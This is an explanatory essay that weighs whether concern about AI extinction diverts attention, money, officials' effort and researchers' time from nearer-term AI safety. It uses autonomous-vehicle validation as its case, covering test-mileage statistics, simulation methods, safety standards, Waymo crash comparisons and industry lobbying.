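# Does concern about AI catastrophe take resources from nearer-term AI safety, such as validating autonomous vehicles?

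## The claim and what would make it true

Some researchers, lawyers and journalists argue that worry about artificial intelligence (AI) wiping out humanity draws attention and resources away from the harm that AI systems do now. They have made this "distraction claim" since at least 2016, mostly about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and sometimes about self-driving cars. Opponents answer that work on extinction risk and work on present harms have different funding sources and often help each other. Whether the claim is true depends on whether work on present harms would have received more attention and resources if fewer people had worried about extinction.

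### The claim about vehicles

The journalist Julia Angwin applied the claim to cars in *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind* (The New York Times, October 2023). An autonomous vehicle's software does all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Angwin wrote that the United States had no federal software safety testing standards for such vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, regulated hardware such as mirrors and airbags, while the states licensed human drivers. In California, a company could get a driverless permit by declaring that it had tested its vehicles and reasonably determined that they were safe.

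Much of the column's evidence of harm came from San Francisco, where the fire chief had testified that autonomous vehicles interfered with firefighting 55 times between January and August. The column also described a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, that ran into an articulated bus after mispredicting its movement. Angwin cited 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot since 2019, but Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that relies on a human at the wheel, so those figures do not describe self-driving vehicles. She granted that the software might drive better than people do, but said that nobody yet had the data to tell.

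Angwin quoted two specialists. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, described a "weird gap" over whether NHTSA or the states should license a computer driver, and called self-driving cars' computer vision "extremely brittle". Heidy Khlaaf, a software safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, called the extinction theories "a distraction tactic to make people chase an infinite amount of risks". She wanted each field that uses AI to have its own safety testing.

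Angwin herself links the missing tests to the extinction theories, writing that many regulators "remain distracted" by disaster scenarios. She cites the AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold, a Politico report that people worried about extinction were leading the British AI task force, and bills in Congress that would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions or require licenses for some high-risk models. None of these examples involves NHTSA or a state licensing department. Cummings, in the quoted remarks, does not blame the gap on anyone's fear of extinction. Khlaaf does allege distraction, but she is talking about AI in general and describes the distraction as a tactic. Angwin therefore documents a gap in oversight and an interest in extinction among politicians, and asserts that the interest helps to explain the gap.

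### From 2016 to 2023

Crawford and Calo (2016), in the Nature article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, argued that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. There were no agreed methods for assessing how those systems affected people over time, and Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying this. The article also discusses driverless cars, but there the distraction is the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to redirect a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Commentators had been applying the puzzle to self-driving cars. Crawford and Calo thought it offered little help in deciding how safe a driverless car should be before it goes on the road, or what tools to use to decide that.

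Calo, a law professor, returned to the subject the next year in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. A notice posted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society presented the essay as a reply to warnings like the entrepreneur Elon Musk's tweet that AI carried "vastly more risk" than North Korea. Calo (2017) wrote that too much attention to an AI apocalypse had "the potential to distract policymakers" and could discourage investment in research on AI's present social impacts. Calo thought the strongest argument against such attention was opportunity cost, meaning what else the same effort could have achieved, but allowed that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserves some attention.

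Specialists continued to discuss the idea. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study, includes a mild version of it, that stories about superintelligence and existential risk are important but may distract from pressing current issues.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations deploying it. In May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet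 Institute, urged people to focus on "problems of today". At the end of that month Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

An editorial in Nature soon told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a phrase that Price (2024) later quoted to rebut it in *Big bang, low bar*. Calo answered the extinction statement in the magazine Undark, writing that giving priority to a speculative risk of annihilation "distracts", this time without the qualifier "potential to". The essay's main reasons are that money and attention are finite and that AI companies gain from the change of subject, but it doesn't measure any loss.

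The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the claim contested and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the matters still open.

### What the terms cover

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers such as Toby Ord include the second part to cover outcomes such as an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that the public argument about AI is mostly about extinction, and that people on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. This makes spending on existential risk hard to count, because a grant for keeping AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen might be classed as existential risk in one tally and as ordinary security in another.

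Nearer-term AI safety is work to prevent harms such as biased decisions and vehicle crashes from AI systems that are already in use or close to it. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to "near term" because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and because the label can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. Here, "nearer-term" describes when a system is in use, regardless of how long its harms last. Some researchers use "safety" only for catastrophic risks from future systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. That definition includes testing driverless cars as well as studying superintelligence.

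Validation means gathering evidence that a finished system is safe enough in the conditions where it will operate. Someone has to decide what "safe enough" means. Calo shows that "safer than humans" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an unaided driver or one with modern safety features, whether the system must be safer on average or in every driving condition, or how much safer it must be. Calo names government, independent certifiers and the companies themselves as candidates to run the tests, and the choice affects whose money and staff could be diverted from validation.

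### Four things that could be diverted

People who make the distraction claim often treat several different losses as one. Bristow and colleagues summarize the complaint as "regulators, academics, and funders" all being distracted at once, and add that people who disagree sometimes dispute that any imbalance exists. It helps to consider four resources separately, because each belongs to different people and can shift without the others.

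Public attention is how much newspapers, voters and social media users focus on a subject. It is the easiest of the four to observe, but it has the least direct effect on vehicle testing. Reduced concern among voters about driverless cars doesn't itself cancel any tests, though officials may feel less pressure to require them.

AI safety work is funded from several sources. A foundation choosing between a study of algorithmic bias and a study of runaway AI might be trading one for the other. But a car company pays for its road tests from a budget that no foundation controls, so a change in philanthropic priorities could affect that budget only indirectly.

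Crawford and Calo, writing in 2016, had researchers' time in mind. A doctoral student who works on controlling superintelligent systems can't work on anything else for some years. Whether this sets back vehicle testing depends on what the student would otherwise have done and whether vehicle engineers can use the results.

Angwin writes about the effort of lawmakers and regulators, which is the resource most closely tied to federal testing standards. It includes committee hours, agency staff and time on the legislative calendar. This effort is also specialized, so the officials who organize a summit on the most capable AI models may never have been responsible for car safety. If they weren't, the summit takes no effort away from it.

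### The counterfactual test

Concern about AI catastrophe diverts resources from nearer-term AI safety if nearer-term safety would have had more resources without that concern. Nobody can directly observe what it would have had.

Concern about AI catastrophe takes money from vehicle testing if testing receives less than it would have without that concern. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on vehicle testing and $2 million on extinction risk, and three years later spends $14 million and $12 million. If it would have spent $18 million on vehicle testing without the concern, then the concern cost vehicle testing $4 million that year, even though both budgets grew. Now suppose the vehicle budget instead falls from $10 million to $7 million because the legislature has cut the whole agency, and that it would have fallen just as far without the concern. Then the concern took nothing from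 vehicle testing, even though the extinction budget rose.

Calo's essay for Undark describes a case of this second kind. Technology companies had recently laid off many members of their privacy, security and ethics teams, which was a loss to nearer-term safety. Calo says this happened because such work is expensive and shareholders dislike paying for it. If that is right, most of those people would probably have lost their jobs even if no one had been talking about extinction.

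In 2017, Calo noted that agencies set specific standards for aviation and food safety, while many robots faced no such requirements. The alarm about AI catastrophe in 2023 therefore cannot have created this gap, though it could have helped it persist. To find out whether it did, one would need to know what regulators would have done without that alarm.

Whether concern about catastrophe diverts resources tends to get mixed up with two other questions, what motivates the concern and whether diversion would be bad. Khlaaf spoke of a tactic, but a tactic can fail, and sincere concern can divert resources without anyone intending it. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could accept that this concern takes money from road safety and consider the money well spent. It would also be possible to think extinction a fantasy and still find no sign of diversion in the budgets. Price,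 who defends attention to catastrophic risk, agrees that time and money are finite and that people must choose. He and Calo disagree mainly about how seriously to take the risk, and settling that disagreement would not show where the money had come from.

### From bias to vehicles

Most of the debate concerns harms unrelated to cars. Swoboda and colleagues, in setting out the argument, name misinformation, privacy violations and algorithmic bias. Calo's 2023 essay lists bias, surveillance, displaced workers and environmental damage. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested the "distraction hypothesis" experimentally, reports public worry about bias, misinformation and job losses.

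Findings about these harms apply only partly to vehicles. Cars already have a federal safety agency and fifty state licensing systems, despite any gaps between them, while no comparable agency exists for biased software in general. A crash also has a date, a place and often a victim whom reporters can name, whereas a person denied a loan by a biased program may never learn that bias was the reason. Public concern about crashes could therefore withstand competing worries better than concern about bias does, or it could simply rise and fall with the latest accident. The findings apply best where vehicles and other AI depend on the same limited resource, such as a legislature's time for AI bills.

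The evidence covers some of the four resources (public attention, lawmakers' and regulators' effort, researchers' time, and money) better than others. Theoretical arguments apply to all four and can show what would have to be true for diversion to happen, but they measure none of them. Survey experiments come closest to meeting the counterfactual test, since researchers decide at random who reads about extinction, but they measure only public attention. Records of web searches, news coverage, bills and publications provide evidence on attention, lawmakers' effort and researchers' time, and grant and budget records provide evidence on money, but none of these records include a comparison group unexposed to the concern. The histories of vehicle oversight in the United States and Britain are the most direct evidence on regulators' effort, and they concern cars from the start, but two countries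 are a small sample. Research programmes that help with both runaway AI and road safety provide evidence on researchers' time and the money that pays for it, because an hour spent on such work is not lost to either.

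## What it takes to validate an autonomous vehicle

Validating an autonomous vehicle takes miles of driving, computing time, skilled work and data that often only the developer holds. Some of these are much scarcer than others, and concern about extinction could hurt validation most by diverting the scarce ones.

### Why road testing is slow

The most direct way to learn whether a driverless car is safe is to drive it in traffic and count the failures. The failures people care about most are deaths, which are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), puts the American rate for 2013 at 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A car five times as deadly would still have a better-than-even chance of completing ten million test miles without killing anyone.

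A short calculation shows how many miles would be enough. Suppose that deaths occur independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with an average of λn. The probability of no deaths at all is:

e^(−λn)

A tester who wants 95% confidence has to drive so far that a car exactly as deadly as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. Writing C for the confidence level, the tester sets e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

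miles needed = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock get the same number from the binomial distribution, which treats every mile as a separate trial. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for individual components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

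ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving, contains the same formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tester who sees a failure before the end can't simply extend the test, because extending failed tests would let too many unsafe systems pass. A test planned from the start to allow one death would require about 435 million miles under the formula. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death.

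Passing this test shows only that a car is probably no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The margin of error shrinks as deaths accumulate, and it reaches 20% after about 96 deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

Their third calculation concerns a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles. This assumes that the human death rate is known exactly and stays put, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. For a fleet that is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so all three tests need far less driving for injuries:

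| What the driving has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

In 2016 the distances needed to test for deaths looked impractical. Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years for the shortest of these tests, 275 million miles, and about 500 years for the longest, 11 billion miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*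 (2026). At that pace the shortest test would take less than a year and a half and the longest 55 years, or fewer if the fleet keeps growing. But Waymo collects these miles while running a taxi service, so they come too late to inform the decision to put the cars on the road.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At Kalra and Paddock's rates, human drivers covering the same distance would have caused about 3.0 deaths and 209 reported injuries.

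Three expected deaths are too few to tell us much about whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time by chance. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, publishes no separate count of them, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result for deaths. With 209 expected injuries, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 30, or somewhat more because some crashes hurt several people, so it would be clear if a fleet had halved injuries.

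The national average is a poor benchmark for a city taxi. It combines freeways and country roads with city streets, and it includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Waymo instead uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

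The choice of benchmark changes the answer a great deal. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1,020 vehicles in injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about 180, which is 82% fewer. Next to the national figure of 209, 180 would look unremarkable. But the two benchmarks don't count quite the same thing, since the national one counts injured people and Waymo's counts vehicles in crashes where someone was hurt. Mixing units can mislead. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's crashed vehicles with the nation's crashes therefore makes the company look much worse than it is.

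The local benchmark is fairer because dense streets produce more crashes per mile. But Waymo still can't adjust it for the higher crash rates late at night, because it has no figures on how much people drive at each hour.

### Scenarios, simulation and the search for rare failures

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through road tests alone and would need other methods as well. The simplest is the scenario test. The tester picks a situation, such as another car cutting in, and describes it with a few numbers, like the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The tester then varies those numbers over many runs, on a track or on a computer. This checks known dangers quickly, but it can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to include.

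Simulation allows more runs and puts nobody at risk. Waymo's researchers used it to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes provides little evidence about the kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

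A tester can look for those by simulating a whole town's traffic and letting the software drive through it. But in realistic traffic, as on real roads, almost nothing goes wrong, so testers use a statistical technique called importance sampling. Suppose that drivers run a certain red light once in 100,000 passes. The simulator makes this happen once in 100 passes, and the tester counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The dangerous events then happen a thousand times as often, and the estimated crash rate is still right on average, provided that the simulator models normal traffic accurately.

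In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. Most of them work at the University of Michigan, and none lists an affiliation with the software's developers, although they were also trying out an assessment they had designed themselves.

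The first part of the assessment resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as turning right, merging into a roundabout and stopping for a pedestrian. To build the cut-in test, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic. They graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers brake in that situation, and chose more of the dangerous ones. They ran every case three times because the software does not always behave the same way. If the car collides in any run, it fails that skill and therefore the whole test.

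Autoware passed six of the 14. It obeyed the traffic light every time and never hit a car that cut in, though it overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 71% of those where an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

The second part used importance sampling in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. Over about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed faults that the fixed scenarios would probably have missed. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed this bug after hearing about it. The software also stopped at a green light to yield to a car facing a red one, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting other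 cars' movements.

Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate that of the cars now carrying passengers. They also left a large part of the system untested, because they gave the software the exact positions of everything around it, bypassing the cameras and sensors, including the computer vision that Cummings had criticized. The simulated human drivers crashed at almost the same rate as real ones, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they react realistically to an autonomous car.

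The researchers also tested real cars on a track. A Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system, passed all ten test cases, which involved a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. Ten cases are far too few to establish that the Tesla is safe. But the tests show that outsiders can test a commercial car without its maker's help, since the team attached only a positioning device to the Tesla.

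### Operating limits, standards and safety cases

A developer can make validation easier by restricting where and when the car drives. Waymo's published crash comparisons cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. If a car never drives in snow, the developer doesn't need to show that it's safe in snow, but the evidence then applies only to the conditions the restrictions allow. When the company opens in a new city, its cars meet conditions that differ from those in which the software was trained, which engineers call distribution shift. Restrictions also fail if the car can't detect that conditions are outside them, for instance when fog forms suddenly.

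ISO 21448 describes how to combine the different kinds of test. It covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. (ISO 26262 covers malfunctions.) The developer first describes the system, lists the ways its behavior could hurt someone, and decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer then looks for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and redesigns or restricts the system where the risk is too high. Testing starts only after these steps. The developer tests the system first in the dangerous situations already listed and then in search of unknown ones, for which the standard recommends real-world driving and long fleet trials. The developer continues to monitor the system after release.

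Searching for unknown dangers again requires the long test distances of the zero-failure rule, so Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the driving. One of the more promising methods splits a rare failure into two steps. For a car to hit an object it failed to see, an object must appear and the system must miss it. The tester can measure how often objects appear and, separately, how often the system misses one, then multiply the results. Both measurements supply evidence faster than waiting for collisions. If the tester has 97.5% confidence in each, the combined confidence is at least 95%. The method goes wrong if the steps depend on each other in ways the tester has overlooked, or if one of the figures comes from an older version of the system that behaved differently.

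All ten methods had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace road testing. Betschinske and colleagues gave simulated road testing poor ratings for its readiness for use and for requiring access to the system's internal software, which outside testers usually lack. They describe their ratings as subjective. Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the work through a subsidiary, and two of the authors work there. Continental would gain from cheaper testing, so its interest can't explain their conclusion that road tests remain necessary.

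UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organization UL first published in 2020, calls for a safety case from the developer. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address but does not prescribe particular tests or a passing score. A developer might claim that the car detects pedestrians reliably at night, and support this with track test results, simulations and an account of what happens when a sensor fails.

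Waymo uses a safety case too. It checks each new version of its software against a set of acceptance criteria before release, and the safety case explains why passing those criteria makes the car safe enough. The method's weakness is that the developer usually writes the argument, chooses the criteria and holds the evidence. The document will omit any hazard the developer's engineers never considered, and an outsider who sees only a summary is unlikely to notice.

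Liu and colleagues consider ISO 21448 and UL 4600 inadequate for driverless cars. They say such standards concentrate on vehicle faults and fixed scenarios, even though the software can behave differently each time it encounters the same situation. This is a fair criticism of any assessment that relies only on a list of scenarios, but it applies less to a safety case, which could include the results of a test like theirs as evidence.

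### Crash records after deployment

Once cars are in service, researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The largest comparison comes from Waymo. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, about 3 instead of 58. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that NHTSA requires, and lets anyone download the data, so others can check the arithmetic.

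The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents. Many were trivial, because companies had to report even the slightest contact, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After excluding some incidents, such as crashes on private property, they judged that 78% of the rest would not have led to a call.

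That left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

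The results broadly agree with Waymo's own research, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) observed, but they vary between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles of driving.

The choice of human benchmark also matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around the city and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Both teams find that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do in San Francisco, but how much less is uncertain.

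Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret. In 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was inside the Waymo, so there were fewer people to hurt. The effect may last, since Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car. It adds that airbags inflate even in an empty car, and crashes in which an airbag inflated are also down by 82%. That is a good reason to think the cars do have fewer serious collisions, though empty seats probably still exaggerate the drop in injuries.

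Some failures don't appear in crash databases, such as a driverless car blocking a fire engine without hitting anything, which San Francisco's fire chief complained about. A car can also crash less often than the average human driver but more often than a careful one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Software updates raise a harder problem, because all these calculations assume the car stays the same. Waymo combines the crashes of every version it has used, since splitting them up would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. An update could therefore make the current cars worse while the long-run average still looked good. Suppose one version stays in service for three months and drives 50 million miles. At Waymo's recent rate it would have about 34 injury crashes, so people would soon notice a version that doubled them. At the national rate, human drivers would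 cause about half a death over the same distance, so a version that doubled the risk of death could be replaced before anyone could tell. To detect such an increase, the public has to rely on the tests the company runs before each release.

### What is scarce

Money for driving is not the main shortage, at least for Waymo, the leading company. Its taxis drive as many miles in a week as the shortest of the injury tests needs. Outside testers have much less money. Liu and colleagues said they tested only 14 skills and kept the track tests small because their resources were limited.

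Getting data is harder than accumulating miles. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report how far their cars have driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes by driverless Cruise cars that might have warranted a call to the police, but without enough mileage data they couldn't compare Cruise's record with human drivers'. Nearly all the crash descriptions they read were partly redacted, and companies had withheld some descriptions entirely.

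People who can judge the evidence are also in short supply. Teoh and colleagues call their own method of reading every description "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Standard codes for damage and crash type would save much of that labor, but there is no such shortcut for a safety case. Someone who knows enough about both software and statistics to see what is missing has to read it.

More money alone would not fill the gap in mileage data. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report their miles by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. Such a rule would cost little compared with the driving, but it needs an authority with the legal power and the will to impose it. If worry about extinction has held validation back, it has more likely done so by taking up the time of officials who could demand this evidence, or engineers who could assess it, than by reducing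 the miles Waymo's fleet drives.

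## The arguments for diversion and the replies

The more serious arguments for the distraction claim are that talk of extinction could take up the time of officials and engineers who are needed for vehicle validation, even if everyone means well. Critics of the claim dispute whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money.

### How concern could crowd out other work

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues offered one explanation of how diversion happens in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They argue that capacity is limited, since a government passes only so many laws a year, a researcher can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also decide what to pay attention to partly by watching one another,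 so a subject that catches on can occupy a whole profession or legislature at once. Extinction catches on easily because it is so severe.

Richards and colleagues think most people who raise the alarm are sincere but haven't considered the side effects. They would keep some of the research, such as work on detecting manipulative AI, because it would be useful soon. They object to calling extinction a "global priority", as the Center for AI Safety's statement did, because giving one thing priority means putting others behind it.

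They also warn that rules designed for superintelligence may suit present problems badly, a harm that larger budgets wouldn't fix. Limits on publishing AI models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Similarly, a law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power would probably miss driving software, which is much smaller than the leading language models.

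Richards and colleagues also claim that putting extinction first hurts work on known risks, but not the reverse. Limited attention alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on either problem is an hour not spent on the other. The claim also depends on the belief that dealing with today's problems removes much of the danger of extinction. Richards and colleagues hold that a rogue AI could wipe out humanity only after people had automated the whole economy or given it control of weapons, and that people could intervene before either happened. Someone who doubts this can reject the asymmetry and still accept that attention is limited.

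In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025), a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a harm that could occur even if time and money were unlimited. Lawmakers who hear about AI safety mainly in connection with extinction may dismiss the subject as science fiction, and the public may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. Kasirzadeh thinks this sidelines the engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems, and points out that people who will never agree on the odds of extinction can still agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. If Kasirzadeh is right, talk of extinction could weaken support for vehicle rules, but Kasirzadeh doesn't measure this effect.

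In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present and future risks could in theory be mutually useful. They think this no longer holds under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would affect, including everyone who might ever be born, so even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present.

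Some advocates reason roughly this way. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, list mistakes by self-driving cars among the problems that skeptics want to put first, and reply that the choice isn't either-or. But they also argue that safe superintelligence could solve the other threats to human survival, and that short-term issues may matter less as time passes. Someone who believes all this might support vehicle testing when there is enough money for everything, but give it the lowest priority otherwise.

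In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that devoting resources to one possible future inevitably redirects them from another future or from a present problem. This is true of any use of resources, so it is weak support for the distraction claim. A senator who spends an hour on superintelligence might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies. Critics still have to show that the resources come from nearer-term AI safety and, for the question about cars, from vehicle oversight in particular.

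### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction claim from the popular media and rebuilt them as a single argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. A further premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

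For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to read the analysis critically, but readers can check the public examples it rests on.

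Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth, and think it more likely that ChatGPT increased first the investment and then the fear. The dates fit this explanation, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, months before the open letter and the extinction statement. They add that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, though it may not.

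Executives are prominent in AI policy, but academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that tobacco and energy executives have long influenced policy heavily, usually while playing down the risks of their products. They infer that AI executives owe their influence to existing power and resources. That is plausible, although a list of signatures is weak evidence of whom politicians listen to. When the Senate began its listening sessions on AI in 2023, critics complained that senators were seeking advice largely from chief executives (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter). The executives may have been invited because of their wealth, but fear of extinction may still have affected what they and the senators discussed.

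Critics often say that companies gain by moving the debate away from their present products. Müller and Spielkamp think extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if it never happens and no longer matter if it does, whereas rules about present products cost money now. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) warns that the rules industry leaders proposed for future rogue systems would further entrench those leaders' power. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that it was really about slowing or misdirecting the European Union's AI Act.

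Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is little evidence of companies consistently steering the debate toward the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature that produced them offline. This example is weak, because a company in a scandal has to talk about its present product even if it would rather discuss something else. Their better reply is that frightening people about AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it.

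Much of the industry has acted as if it agreed. The press report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign in Washington led by IBM and Meta, whose newer participants include the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The campaign persuaded some important lawmakers to soften their warnings about the most capable models. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that such models left him "freaked out", was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on them. More recently, the newsletter *The Influence Machine* reports that an industry-backed political group has spent more than $4.4 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favors AI safety rules and is running for Congress.

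Companies would be unlikely to pay for such campaigns if they thought alarm about advanced AI protected them. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement did not lead the Washington campaign. A company could still gain from alarm that hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company.

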